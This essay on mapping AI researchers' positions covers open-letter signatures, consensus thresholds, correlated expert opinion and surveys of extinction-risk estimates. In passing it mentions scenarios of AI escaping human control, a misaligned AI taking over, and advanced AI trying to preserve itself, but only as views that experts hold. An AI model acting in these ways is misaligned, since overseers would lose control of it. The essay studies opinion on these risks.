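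The superintelligence statement divided people who had agreed in 2023. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025) lists four of Anthropic's leaders as having signed the sentence on extinction. Its *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025), which covers eight AI companies, shows that none of those four had signed the call for a prohibition, though six of Anthropic's staff had, along with four at OpenAI and five at Google DeepMind. The only company leader who had signed was Peng Zhang, who runs the Chinese company Z.ai. The simplest explanation is that executives can believe superintelligence is dangerous and still prefer that their own company build it.

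Signers of the 2025 statement may also disagree about what it would prohibit. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the blogger Zvi takes it to mean that nobody should do anything with a substantial chance of directly creating superintelligence under present conditions. He thinks people can establish that principle without asking for a particular policy. Scher and colleagues at MIRI offer a draft treaty as an example of what the prohibition could look like, though plenty of people could sign the statement and oppose that treaty. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek's R1 model had already used.

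### How accelerationists and safety researchers signed the same text

*The MisAnthropic Statement* appeared on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. Its signers include Nate Soares, who wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, which hosts openly available models, and Rumman Chowdhury, who founded the company Humane Intelligence, also signed. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that Dan Hendrycks, whose organisation led the effort, admitted that the signers "disagree on almost everything".

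The petition's first sentence describes Anthropic's warning that AI able to improve itself could concentrate power and escape human control, but the wording doesn't require signers to believe the warning. Someone who thinks it is exaggerated can sign because they suspect the company is using fear to gain power. Max Tegmark, who takes the warning seriously, accused Anthropic of warning about extinction in public while boasting to investors about its progress, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026).

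The word "safe" is just as ambiguous. If the signers had to restate their complaint without it, as Chalmers recommends for contested terms, some would probably name the company's AI as the danger and others the company's influence. The statement is decent evidence that people with very different views distrust Anthropic, but it is too ambiguous to establish their views on loss of control.

Like Amodei, several of the signers, including Hendrycks, the xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin and the legal scholar Laurence Tribe, had signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk. They agreed with him that the risk deserved priority, but they didn't agree on whether his company was making it worse.

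### Interviews with signers of the pause letter

Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, then students at MIT, asked signers of the pause letter why they had signed. They emailed the first hundred signers with public addresses, and nearly every early signer connected with MIT. From 143 emails they got 37 contributions. They spoke with 21 of the signers, and the others answered written questions. Everyone they interviewed read and approved how the paper represented them.

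Almost nobody had signed with much hope of a six-month pause. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted any signer expected one. Several thought a pause was unrealistic or even the wrong step. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a researcher at Northeastern University, thought the letter's request and its reasons were both wrong, but he expected the famous names on it to give it public impact. One anonymous signer hadn't read all of it. Few said they had signed because they agreed with all or even most of the text.

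It is harder to tell how many signers shared the letter's fear of catastrophe. On whether they envisioned the apocalyptic scenario, the paper's summary reads "Nor did a large majority", which could mean that most didn't, or only that fewer than a large majority did. The first reading is more likely, because the paper later describes "a few" signers as aligned with the letter's focus on existential risk and many as far more concerned with present problems, including misinformation, fraud, job losses and the power of large companies.

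These signatories all agreed that AI was developing too fast without restraint, and none thought it could be left entirely to the free market, but they disagreed about what to do. James Koppel, a software researcher, thought that nobody should develop systems more powerful than GPT-4 if there was even a 1% chance that they would wipe out humanity. Perilli didn't want OpenAI or any other company to stop its work. A map based on signatures would not show this disagreement.

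Only 26% of the people contacted replied, MIT was overrepresented, and signers with reservations may have been especially keen to explain themselves, so the study can't show what share of all signers wanted a pause. But many early signers were experts whom the Future of Life Institute had approached personally, the kind of people a position map would include. For that group, signing a long letter is not enough to show that a person accepts its main request.

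### What a missing signature shows

Most people who don't sign a letter never explain why, and many never saw it. Those who do explain can have opposite reasons. Andrew Ng didn't sign the pause letter because he thought a pause was a terrible idea. Eliezer Yudkowsky also refused to sign, writing in *Time* that the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. Treating a missing signature as a rejection of the letter's concerns would make Yudkowsky appear less worried than Vardi, who signed.

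Critics may also agree with part of a text. The linguist Emily Bender co-wrote the first paper that the pause letter cites. In Popular Science's *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter*, she agrees with the letter that AI labs are in an out-of-control race, but denies that anyone has built or is building a "digital mind".

In July 2026, observers mistook Anthropic's missing signature for opposition to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. More than 50 companies, but not Anthropic, had signed a letter arguing that American leadership in AI depends on these models, according to Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*. The investor David Sacks wrote that the entire industry except Anthropic had come out in favour of open source, and another investor, Bill Gurley, attributed the company's reluctance to its business interests, The Next Web reported. But Amodei supported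 open weights, with mandatory testing and a stand against "industrial distillation", in which one company trains its model on another's outputs at scale, according to The State of AI's summary of his position. "Accepts with a condition" would be a fair code for this position. Gurley could still be right about the motive, but that belongs in a different field.

People may also stay silent out of caution. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #86* argues that researchers avoid criticising Anthropic for fear of losing funding or career opportunities. The Center organised the statement against Anthropic, so it has an interest in explaining away missing names. Its explanation is still plausible, since the company's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity and some of that money will probably go to AI safety. Hinton, Bengio and Russell, who signed both the 2023 sentence and the 2025 statement,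 aren't among the signers featured on the 2026 statement's website. Without further evidence, their position on Anthropic should be recorded as "not stated".

### Reports that experts negotiate

A consensus report goes through more discussion than an open letter, but its claims are even harder to trace to individuals. More than 100 experts contributed to the second and latest full edition of the International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026. A panel with members nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations commented on the drafts, but the independent writers had the final say over the content. By contrast, governments approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line. The AI report doesn't recommend policies, so its contributors can avoid many of the questions that would divide them.

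The report describes disagreements without naming who holds each view. It notes that experts differ widely on how likely people are to lose control of AI, and that economists disagree about whether new jobs will make up for those that AI replaces. Someone who considers loss of control implausible and someone who expects it can both approve the statement that experts differ, so a map can't use the report to fill in either person's position. The report is more useful for choosing the map's columns, because each point it marks as disputed is a good candidate.

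The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities came from an April 2025 conference of about 100 people from 11 countries, including researchers from American and Chinese institutions and from competing AI companies. The organisers sent participants a draft and revised it over several rounds of written and in-person comments. The final text covers three kinds of technical research: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling systems after they are built. It is meant to collect points of broad agreement and doesn't record who objected to what.

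The participants agreed on what research is worth doing, which is easier than agreeing on how dangerous AI is. A company that expects its systems to be safe can still want better tests, partly because an accident at a competitor could damage the whole industry. The document is good evidence that researchers should study how to control advanced AI, but very little evidence that people are likely to lose control of it.

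### Beatty on masked disagreement

In "Masking Disagreement among Experts" (2006), the philosopher of science John Beatty examined how a consensus report comes about. He studied a panel of geneticists that the US National Academy of Sciences asked in the 1950s to advise on the maximum acceptable dose of radiation. The members disagreed about the science and had to choose between presenting a consensus and reporting accurately how far apart they were. They also worried that the public might not trust experts who disagreed openly.

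Beatty argues that experts can jointly accept a position, letting it stand as the group's view, without each of them believing it. Suppose three experts put the chance of losing control of AI this century at 1%, 15% and 60%. They might all agree to publish the sentence "loss of control is a serious risk that deserves urgent research", although the first would have left out "serious", the second would have given a number, and the third would have called for a halt to development. Nobody could work out the three estimates from the published sentence. Sherman Kent's colleagues at the CIA did much the same when they approved the phrase "a serious possibility".

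A joint text can still guide policy. A government has to set one radiation limit even if its advisers prefer different ones, and a limit they can all defend is less likely to be dropped when an adviser is replaced. Incompletely theorized agreements are useful for the same reason. In the invented example, a minister deciding whether to fund research could safely rely on the sentence, because all three experts support the funding.

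The reply is weaker if the hidden disagreement would change the decision. A minister considering a halt to AI development needs to know if one adviser puts the chance of disaster at 60% and another puts it at 1%. The panel could publish the range next to the agreed sentence. A position map needs that range in any case, since its purpose is to show what each person thinks.

### Rules for coding a signature

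Once the signer or their employer has confirmed the signature, the coder should divide the signed text into separate claims, leaving out any accompanying introduction, press release or FAQ. Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) warns that its answers don't necessarily reflect the signers' views.

If a text makes a single claim, a signature is enough to record "accepts". For a longer text, it is safer to record "accepts" only for the main request, labeled "signature only", and to mark the other claims "not stated". Any explanation from the signer overrides these entries. The reason field stays empty until the signer gives a reason, even if the text itself gives many.

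Some signers attach reservations, and the cell should record them. The list of endorsers published with Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) includes the Project Liberty Institute, which supported the "animating vision" of a declaration on AI but wrote that some provisions on liability needed more work. Coding the institute as simply accepting those provisions would be wrong.

Applied to people discussed above, the rules give these entries:

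| Evidence | Claim | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei signed the sentence on extinction | Reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority | Accepts |
| The same signature | AI companies should slow down | Not stated |
| Hinton signed the superintelligence statement | Governments should prohibit the development of superintelligence | Accepts with a condition |
| Perilli signed the pause letter, then gave an interview | AI labs should stop training more powerful systems for six months | Rejects, based on the interview |
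| Verdon signed the statement on Anthropic | AI could escape human control | Not stated |
| Yudkowsky explained why he didn't sign the pause letter | A six-month pause would be enough | Rejects |
| A researcher contributed to the International AI Safety Report | People are likely to lose control of AI | Not stated |

Column totals need a separate count of "signature only" entries. If 12 of 20 people are recorded as accepting a claim, but the only evidence for five of them is a signature on a long letter, the map should show both the 12 and the seven who accept it in their own words. The interviews with signers of the pause letter suggest that some of the other five would reject the claim if asked.

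## Deciding when agreement amounts to consensus

If 12 of the 20 people on a map accept a claim, a journalist could accurately write either that most experts agree or that experts are divided. "Consensus" has no agreed minimum, even in fields where formal decisions depend on it. Medical researchers often use the Delphi method, in which a panel of experts answers questions anonymously over several rounds and sees a summary of the replies between rounds. *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus* covers 287 of these studies, 81% of which defined consensus as a certain percentage of the panel agreeing. The most common cut-offs were 70% (87 studies), 80% (67) and 75% (49). *Delphi Technique in Health Sciences* cites another review in which the cut-offs ranged from 20% to 100%.

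Researchers sometimes choose a consensus threshold for weak reasons. *Towards a standardised definition of full-time culture*, the protocol for a Norwegian study of nursing staff, chose 80% because it was the strictest of the three usual levels. It is better to base the threshold on what the reader wants to know.

### Majority, 80% or no serious dissent

| Threshold | What it takes in a map of 20 | Question it suits |
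|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 11 people accept | Which way do these researchers lean? |
| 80% | 16 people accept | Can a newcomer treat the claim as common ground? |
| No serious dissent | Nobody rejects the claim with a published argument | Is it safe to build a plan that fails if the claim is false? |

A simple majority is enough for a funder who has to choose between two approaches and wants to know which is more popular. But a majority of six out of 11 people disappears if one of the six changes their mind, so it can't support the claim that "experts agree".

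The 80% rule allows for the few dissenters found in almost any field, but it is stricter in small groups. If a map covers eight researchers, six make only 75%, so seven must agree, or 87.5%. *Assessing Intellectual Disability in Culturally and Linguistically Diverse Adults* set its threshold at 85% because its panel was small. It sent statements with 70 to 85% support back to the panel for another round and reported those that still fell short as areas of divergence. Position maps should also report claims that fall short of consensus, since newcomers need to know which claims split the field.

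The "no serious dissent" rule suits decisions where a mistake would be very harmful. A regulator who relies on the claim "today's models cannot escape human control" should care more about one good argument against it than about how many people accept it. But a mapmaker can dismiss inconvenient critics as not "serious" unless the rule defines in advance whose dissent counts. Claims are also less likely to pass as the map covers more researchers. If 3% of researchers reject a claim, a random sample of 20 will include no dissenter about 54% of the time, but a sample of 100 will include none only about 5% of the time.

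The mapmaker should set the threshold for consensus, and decide how to count researchers who haven't stated a position, before counting begins. Many Delphi studies don't define consensus in advance. *Delphi Technique in Health Sciences* reports that 88.9% of authors in one review did, but only 43 to 47% in three others.

Some panels also require experts to agree with the evidence for a statement. *Global expert consensus on the importance of secondary stroke prevention* required at least 75% of the experts to agree with both the statement and its evidence. A position map could apply a similar test, and claims that people accept for incompatible reasons would often fail it.

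### Two groups with the same median

Counting acceptances works badly for probabilities. Here are the estimates of two invented groups of nine researchers for the chance that AI causes human extinction this century:

| | Estimates (%) | Median | Accept "at least 10%" | Within 5 points of the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 7, 8, 9, 9, 10, 11, 12, 13, 15 | 10% | 5 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Group B | 1, 1, 1, 2, 10, 60, 70, 80, 90 | 10% | 5 of 9 | 1 of 9 |

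The two groups have the same median and the same number of acceptances, so they would look identical on a map that showed only those figures. But the members of Group A more or less agree, while Group B has four people who think extinction very unlikely, four who think it more likely than not, and one in between whose estimate is the median. If new evidence changed that one person's mind, Group B's median could move from 10% to 60%.

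The mean would distinguish the groups here (about 10% against 35%), but it can't show whether a few people or half the group raised it. With 20 people, no summary is needed because all 20 estimates fit on one line as dots.

Estimates given as ranges should be plotted as ranges. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, quotes Jan Leike of Anthropic as sharing an interviewer's guess of more than 10% and less than 90%. Plotting the midpoint would assign him 50%, a number he didn't give. The page also points out that two people with the same high estimate may have different reasons for it. One may think the world can't prevent a catastrophe, and the other that it can but won't. A single dot hides that difference, so it helps to plot conditional estimates separately where people have given them.

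### How weaker wording creates consensus

In the stroke study, statements that missed the threshold went back to the panel with new wording. *Lung Ultrasound-Guided Non-Fiberobronchoscopic Bronchoalveolar Lavage for Neonatal Atelectatic Pulmonary Disease Treatment*, a guideline for doctors who treat newborns, allowed up to three rounds of rewording and returning statements to the panel. Rewording may fix a sentence that confused panelists, but it may also just remove the part they disputed.

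Suppose ten researchers put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1, 2, 5, 8, 10, 15, 20, 30, 60 and 90%.

| Claim: the chance is | Accept | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| above zero | 10 of 10 | Only that a catastrophe is impossible |
| at least 1% | 10 of 10 | Estimates below 1% |
| at least 5% | 8 of 10 | Estimates below 5% |
| at least 10% | 6 of 10 | Estimates below 10% |
| at least 50% | 2 of 10 | Estimates below 50% |

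A mapmaker can always find a consensus by moving up the table to a weaker version of the claim, but each weaker version is less informative. Reporting the strongest version that still passes limits this loss. With an 80% threshold, that version is "at least 5%", and printing the next version down beside it ("at least 10%: 6 of 10") shows where agreement runs out. The choice of threshold determines which point in the distribution is reported. A simple majority would allow "at least 10%", and a rule that nobody may reject the claim would allow only "at least 1%".

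An upper limit is also worth reporting, because a reader who sees only the lower limit might think that most of the group expects disaster. Eight of the ten also accept "at most 30%".

The 2023 statement on extinction risk was worded weakly enough that people with very different estimates of the risk could sign it. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* quotes eleven of the signers. Shane Legg, asked in 2011 about the period just after human-level AI, had said "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", while Dan Hendrycks had put his P(doom) above 80%. Because all eleven signed, the statement passes any threshold for consensus among them.

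A claim without numbers can be weakened in more than one way. Suppose only 10 of 20 people accept "companies must let outside auditors test their models and must publish the results". Support might rise to 16 if the claim dropped the publication requirement, or if it kept that requirement but let companies run the tests themselves. Neither weaker claim implies the other, so the map should report both. Ideally the mapmaker writes all the versions before looking at any positions, because someone who tries enough wordings afterwards will find one that just meets the threshold for consensus.

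### Why 80% support for each claim is not a shared view

Of the ten researchers above, eight accept "at least 5%" and eight accept "at most 30%", but only six accept both. With more claims, there may be no researcher who accepts all of them, even if eight accept each one.

Suppose 8 of 10 people accept each of five claims. At most 8 of them accept all five, and exactly 8 do if the same two people reject every claim.

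For the lower bound, count the refusals. Each claim has two, so five claims have ten. One refusal is enough to stop a person from accepting all five, so ten refusals can rule out at most ten people:

10 − (2 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 2) = 0

Each of five claims can have the support of eight people out of ten even if nobody accepts all five. This happens if each person rejects exactly one claim. With only four claims, there would be eight rejections, so at least two people would have to accept every claim. If people's positions on the five claims were unrelated, about three of the ten would accept them all, since 10 × 0.8⁵ ≈ 3.3.

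So a summary that lists five points of consensus could describe a set of views that none of the ten people holds. Unlike the discursive dilemma, this doesn't require the claims to form an argument. The newborn guideline contains 17 recommendations and required more than 85% agreement for each. That rule alone doesn't guarantee that a single expert agreed with all 17, because 17 lots of nearly 15% add up to far more than the whole panel. (Doctors on one panel probably do overlap a good deal, so the real number was likely well above zero.)

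A mapmaker who can see each person's row can look for the largest set of claims where at least eight people accept every claim in it, instead of relying on bounds. If that set contains three claims, those three are the shared view.

### What Hinton thinks before and after listening to others

So far each person has counted as one opinion, but researchers read each other and adjust their views. An *independent impression* is what a person believes before adjusting for what others think, and an *all-things-considered view* is what they believe afterward. Christiano uses the second phrase differently, so you can't tell from the label alone which kind of number someone is giving.

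In June 2024, Geoffrey Hinton gave both a personal estimate of existential risk and one that accounted for other people's opinions, in a recorded question-and-answer session with METR, a group that evaluates AI models. He said he actually thought the risk was more than 50%, but "I don't say that because there are other people who think it's less". Taking into account the opinions of everybody he knew, he arrived at 10 to 20%. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* correctly introduces the figure of more than 50% as his personal estimate, but omits the much lower one he gave immediately afterwards. Most news reports quote only the 10 to 20%.

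Adjustment of this kind can produce a consensus without any new evidence. Suppose five researchers start with independent impressions of 2, 4, 10, 24 and 60%. After comparing notes, each moves halfway to the group's average of 20%, and their estimates become 11, 12, 15, 22 and 40%. Three of the five accepted "at least 10%" before the conversation, and all five do afterwards. Each of them may have been reasonable to move, but someone who reads the unanimous result as five separate judgements will be too confident in it.

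AI timelines are forecasts of when very capable AI will arrive. In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, Clarke (2022) suspected that few of the people who gave timelines had worked them out for themselves. If so, people were treating each other's forecasts as independent when most of the underlying knowledge came from perhaps ten people, which could make everyone overconfident.

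Clarke and a co-author tested part of this with a survey published in 2023. In October 2022, 91 readers of LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum named, in order, the three people they deferred to most on AI timelines. The most common answers were themselves and Ajeya Cotra, who had written a long forecasting report for the funder Open Philanthropy. Each was named at least twice as often as anyone else. Next came Kokotajlo, Christiano, Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, each named roughly twice as often as anyone below them. Giving three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third changed the order slightly but not the general picture.

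Three of those five outside names (Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano) relied on similar assumptions or arguments, so the survey also grouped them as one source. There was probably more deference than the answers suggest, because some of the less popular names may themselves have deferred to the popular ones, and because people like to say they have their own view. One reader commented that even a view they thought of as their own owed a lot to hearing Cotra's and Kokotajlo's dates.

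Anyone could answer the survey, and the answers are four years old, so they can't show whom AI researchers follow now. But they are decent evidence that hundreds of opinions on timelines within a community can come from only a handful of sources.

### How many opinions 20 researchers are worth

Statisticians have a formula for discounting estimates that tend to go wrong together. Suppose *n* researchers each estimate the same quantity, their errors are equally large on average, and the errors of any two of them have correlation *r*. If σ² is the variance of one researcher's error, the variance of the error in their average is

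σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) ÷ n

With independent errors it would be σ² divided by the number of researchers. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent opinions:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

For 20 researchers with a correlation of 0.3:

20 ÷ (1 + 19 × 0.3) = 20 ÷ 6.7 ≈ 3

If the errors of 20 researchers have a pairwise correlation of 0.3, their average is about as accurate as the average of three independent researchers. Adding more people hardly helps. A hundred researchers with the same correlation are equivalent to about 3.3 independent ones, which is also roughly the limit (1 ÷ 0.3) for a group of any size. At a correlation of 0.1, the original 20 would be equivalent to about 7 independent researchers, and at 0.5, to about 2.

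The formula assumes that everyone is equally accurate, that every pair has the same correlation and that the mapmaker takes a plain average. Real researchers come in clusters, so the correlation varies between pairs. If 15 colleagues have errors that correlate at 0.9, they count as about 1.1 independent opinions, while five people outside the cluster with unrelated errors count as five. If the two groups disagree, a head count would still show 75% support for the colleagues' view.

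Nobody knows the right value of *r* for AI researchers, and how often they agree doesn't reveal it. Barnett (2019) points out in *Belief Dependence* that two people who each answer correctly five times in six must agree at least two thirds of the time, even if they have never met. The value of *r* depends on whether they are wrong together, which nobody can check for extinction forecasts. The formula is therefore best used to test whether a conclusion would hold if the 20 opinions were worth only three.

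The discount applies only when somebody uses the count as evidence that a claim is true. A legislator who wants to know which researchers would support a bill should count all 20, however they reached their views.

### Goldman, Coady and Lackey on experts who follow others

Philosophers disagree about whether such a discount is right even in principle. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) considered a novice who hears two experts contradict each other and is tempted to side with the one who has more supporters. He imagined a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes, so that even a thousand of them would give the novice no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion.

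Goldman's argument uses likelihood ratios, which measure how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. When experts X and Y both accept a claim, the ratio is

[P(X accepts, if true) ÷ P(X accepts, if false)] × [P(Y accepts, given that X does, if true) ÷ P(Y accepts, given that X does, if false)]

For a blind follower, both probabilities in the second bracket are 1, so the bracket cancels out. It also cancels out if Y follows X only 80% or 40% of the time, as long as that rate is the same whether the claim is true or false. Y's agreement adds evidence for the claim only if Y is more likely to agree with X when X is right.

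Some numbers show what is at stake. Suppose X answers correctly five times in six and the novice starts with even odds.

| The second expert | Novice's confidence after both accept |
|---|---|
| Copies X blindly | 83%, the same as with X alone |
| Checks X's answer and catches half of any mistakes | 91% |
| Works separately and is as reliable as X | 96% |

Goldman concluded that a small group can outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable and more independent of each other. He thought a novice could often expect scientists to be somewhat independent, since they run separate experiments and criticise each other's reasons. But he doubted that a novice could usually judge this well enough to let a modest majority decide.

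Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, replied that the principle behind this argument is not true in general, that its formal proof relies on an illegitimate assumption and that the examples are unconvincing. He gave a qualified defence of siding with the majority of experts. But he granted that Goldman was getting at something important, which he explained using what economists call information cascades. In a cascade, people copy earlier choices instead of using what they know themselves, so agreement among many people can result from two or three early choices.

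Jennifer Lackey went further in 2013, arguing that no rule is needed to discount dependent opinions. Barnett, who opposes her conclusion, explains her argument with a logic exam in which Chad copies Beth's answer. If Chad first checked the answer, or at least considered whether Beth is good at logic, his agreement is some evidence that she is right. If he copied without thinking, his opinion is worthless as evidence, but Lackey says that is because he was being irrational, not because he got the answer from Beth.

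Barnett answers that an opinion adds nothing if an observer could have predicted it with certainty from the opinions already known. This explains the cases that support Lackey, because Chad's opinion is not fully predictable if he might have caught a mistake. It also explains a case that her diagnosis doesn't, in which millions of people judge the sex of a chicken by the way it struts, a method that is right 90% of the time and that nobody misapplies. One person uses an equally reliable method based on head movements and gets the opposite answer. The millions deserve no more weight than this one person, even though everyone is rational and nobody has copied anyone else.

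Barnett seems to have the better argument, and the chicken case is most relevant to AI safety. Kokotajlo and Lifland both relied heavily on time horizons when they moved their forecasts earlier in 2026. If that measure is misleading, both will be wrong in the same direction, however carefully each reasoned. A map that recorded only who had talked to whom would miss this shared reliance on one measure.

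Independence isn't always an improvement, though. *The Value of Independence between Experts* (Wright 2024) shows that one attempt to prove mathematically that more independent groups are more reliable had assumed its conclusion. The proof assumed that both groups were equally likely to agree on a true claim. If it had assumed instead that they were equally likely to agree on a false one, the more dependent group would have been more reliable. Wright thinks independence is valuable because people with different knowledge catch different mistakes, which they can also do by talking to each other. Two experts may together rule out an alternative that neither could have ruled out alone, which makes their opinions both more dependent on each other and more reliable.

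Recording where an opinion came from is more useful to a mapmaker than multiplying it by a discount. Clarke suggested sentences people could use to disclose this, such as "I just defer to Ajeya's timelines", followed by the reason. A cell can note the same information in a few words, including any model or dataset that several people share. If a person hasn't said where their opinion came from, the right entry is "unclear".

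Barnett also describes someone who surveys three friends and adopts the majority answer. She may be more reliable than any of them, but her opinion adds nothing for anyone who already has theirs. Hinton's 10 to 20% adds almost as little if the map already includes many of the colleagues whose opinions he took into account. His row should hold two entries for June 2024, "more than 50%, independent impression" and "10 to 20%, after weighing others' opinions", and only the first should count as a separate judgement.

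## Checking the map with the researchers and against surveys

A finished map usually has many entries marked "inferred" or "unclear". The easiest way to improve them is to show each researcher their own row and ask what is wrong with it.

In 2022 Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland, who later worked on *AI 2027*, published *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, an overview of 24 approaches that took about 75 hours to produce. They warned that the people it described had not endorsed it and that they expected it to contain mistakes. They hoped readers would correct these, citing Cunningham's Law, the saying that the best way to get a right answer on the internet is to post a wrong one.

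Checking with the researchers worked fairly well. Staff from DeepMind, the Center for AI Safety and the Center on Long-Term Risk replied in the comments, and five of the 24 entries now include corrections or wording from people involved in the work.

| Type | What people corrected | Could a careful outsider have known? |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | The Center for AI Safety addresses industry as well as academics; DeepMind's safety teams work on about ten topics | Mostly, except for unpublished projects |
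| Aims | The Cooperative AI Foundation shares staff with the Center on Long-Term Risk but doesn't focus on futures full of suffering; the Truthful AI project wants to make society better at solving hard problems, and isn't attempting the hard part of alignment itself | Partly |
| Reasons | The Center for AI Safety wants philosophers to clarify problems, its own researchers to turn them into experiments, and the wider field to improve the results | Hardly |

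The last row comes from Thomas Woodside, who had worked at the Center since it began and comments as ThomasW. He thought the entry was fairly good for one written by an outsider. He also mentioned a plan to provide academics with computing power, which no search could have found because the Center had never announced it. Replying also led him to write down things about the Center's strategy for the first time. Showing people their entries can therefore produce new evidence as well as correct mistakes.

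But Woodside added that nobody else at the Center had reviewed his comment, and that he didn't know how much its head, Dan Hendrycks, liked this account of the strategy. A map of individual researchers should therefore list the comment only under Woodside. Rohin Shah made a similar point about DeepMind, saying that one could describe particular people's agendas but that the safety teams had no single agenda. A colleague put the alignment team's P(doom) at 10 to 50%, a range too wide to show what any one member believes.

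The other 19 entries have no such notes. The researchers may have approved of their entries, never seen them or been too busy to reply. They also have less reason to complain about an error that flatters them. A mapmaker should therefore record "sent, no reply" rather than "confirmed".

It is better to ask researchers privately before publication and send them the quotation with the proposed code, so they can see whether the mapmaker misread the text or found the wrong text. The mapmaker then records each answer as its own dated entry, like any other new statement.

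### Letting people fill in the form

People can also enter their own positions, as on the blank chart in Bensinger's *AI Views Snapshots*. This can reveal positions that don't appear in their published work. Similarly, researchers who rated their own climate papers identified positions that readers of the abstracts had missed.

The drawback is that people who know others are looking may change answers that seem inconsistent, or choose a number they would be comfortable defending. Hinton, for example, usually gives a lower figure than his own estimate. In a discussion of Bensinger's earlier survey, *"Existential risk from AI" survey results*, a reader suggested several small effects that might explain why its estimates differed from others, including that publicity or attribution favours lower figures and that people answered differently because they knew who was asking. Both were guesses,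 but both could apply to a chart that people post publicly at Bensinger's invitation.

In a published argument, by contrast, the researcher picked the question, gave reasons and had to face critics, but may have skipped the claim the mapmaker cares about. The mapmaker should therefore code a position from the self-report when the published text is missing or ambiguous, and print both when they conflict. If a researcher writes that the risk is "small" and then enters 30% on a form, for example, printing both helps readers understand what the researcher means by "small".

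### What people say in interviews

An interviewer can find out whether a person accepts the question. Euan McLean conducted the 17 interviews in *Big Picture AI Safety* between March 2023 and February 2024. He asked about "human-level AI", which he defined as AI that does roughly all economically valuable thinking tasks more cheaply than a person. Participants often told him it was a bad definition and answered a question they liked better. On a fixed form, their answers would have looked comparable even though they had different questions in mind.

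McLean found more opposition to the standard views than he had expected, and concluded that the field is more divided on many important questions than an outsider might infer. Of the 17 people interviewed, seven accepted to some degree the best-known story, in which a misaligned AI takes over, and two explicitly disagreed. He warned against counting the other eight as opponents, since not every topic came up in every interview. Even interviews can leave a person's view unknown, so support among the 17 could be anywhere from 7 (41%) to 15 (88%).

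Some of his results are also inferences. One chart shows how many breakthroughs as large as the Transformer participants think are still needed to reach human-level AI. He asked some of them and judged the others' views "from the vibe of the conversation". He discloses this, and a map would also need to label the positions it infers.

McLean's sample left out people at both ends of the debate. Everyone he asked was at least somewhat persuaded that AI is an existential risk, and nobody from MIRI was available, although many participants criticised it. Support for the takeover story would probably have been higher with MIRI's researchers included and lower with outside sceptics. The dissent he found came from people already inside the field, and a map of the field's most famous names could easily miss it.

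Interviews are particularly good at finding reasons that don't appear in papers. The relative optimists whom AI Impacts interviewed in 2019 were mostly technical researchers, but much of their optimism rested on nontechnical reasons. Some expected AI researchers to stop and repair a faulty system instead of patching it and putting it back into use. Others noted that many technical problems seem hopeless and still get solved within about ten years. The interviewer thought economists or sociologists might be better judges of some of these claims. Technical papers have little room for such claims, so a map based on papers would probably leave the reason field empty or fill it with the wrong reason.

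The label "optimist" needs checking too. Shah's estimate of a 90% chance of safety still leaves a 10% chance of disaster, but someone who coded his position from the label might have recorded that he saw no serious danger.

### What a survey adds

Quotations and interviews can't show how common a view is. Grace (2017), in *AI hopes and fears in numbers*, explained that a good collection of quotations can prove that worry about AI is no longer fringe. To estimate the distribution of opinion from them, a reader would also need to know how many researchers there are, how prominent they are and which views tend to get published.

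Grace's team at AI Impacts got answers from 355 machine learning researchers on how good or bad advanced AI would be for humanity, while nearly four times as many didn't answer. The invitation mentioned only progress in the field and offered money, so that people's opinions wouldn't affect whether they took part. Three quarters of those who agreed to take the survey reached this question, so Grace guessed that the sample was reasonably representative of researchers who publish in good venues. She also warned that people who expect an extremely bad outcome may still not support safety research, because they may think the situation is hopeless.

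The newest survey in the series came out in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) ("It isn't only the tech companies' rebels who are afraid"), the team wrote to 19,874 addresses and analysed 1,580 responses. The median estimate of the chance of extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, was 10%, up from 5% in the 2023 survey but below the Summit survey's 25%. On a pooled version of the question, 51% of researchers put the chance at 10% or more.

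Researchers filled in the new survey in December 2024, almost two years ago. It also probably has too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the six venues the team used to find participants. A map that includes those companies' researchers in late 2026 covers a different group at a different time, so the map and the survey could differ without either being wrong.

The wording of the question matters at least as much. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a British survey in which only 3% of researchers named existential risk as their single biggest worry about AI. The article calls the figure incomplete, because a larger group worried about controlling or aligning future systems. The 3% is compatible with the 51%, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 10% and still worry most about misinformation,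 which they can already see.

### Field's 111 experts

A survey can also show which beliefs go together. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a large machine learning conference, and received 111 responses. Those who thought future AI systems would be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that people could always turn them off and that catastrophic risks were overstated. Those who expected advanced AI to try to preserve itself tended to be concerned about catastrophe. Field calls these worldviews AI as a "controllable tool" and AI as an "uncontrollable agent".

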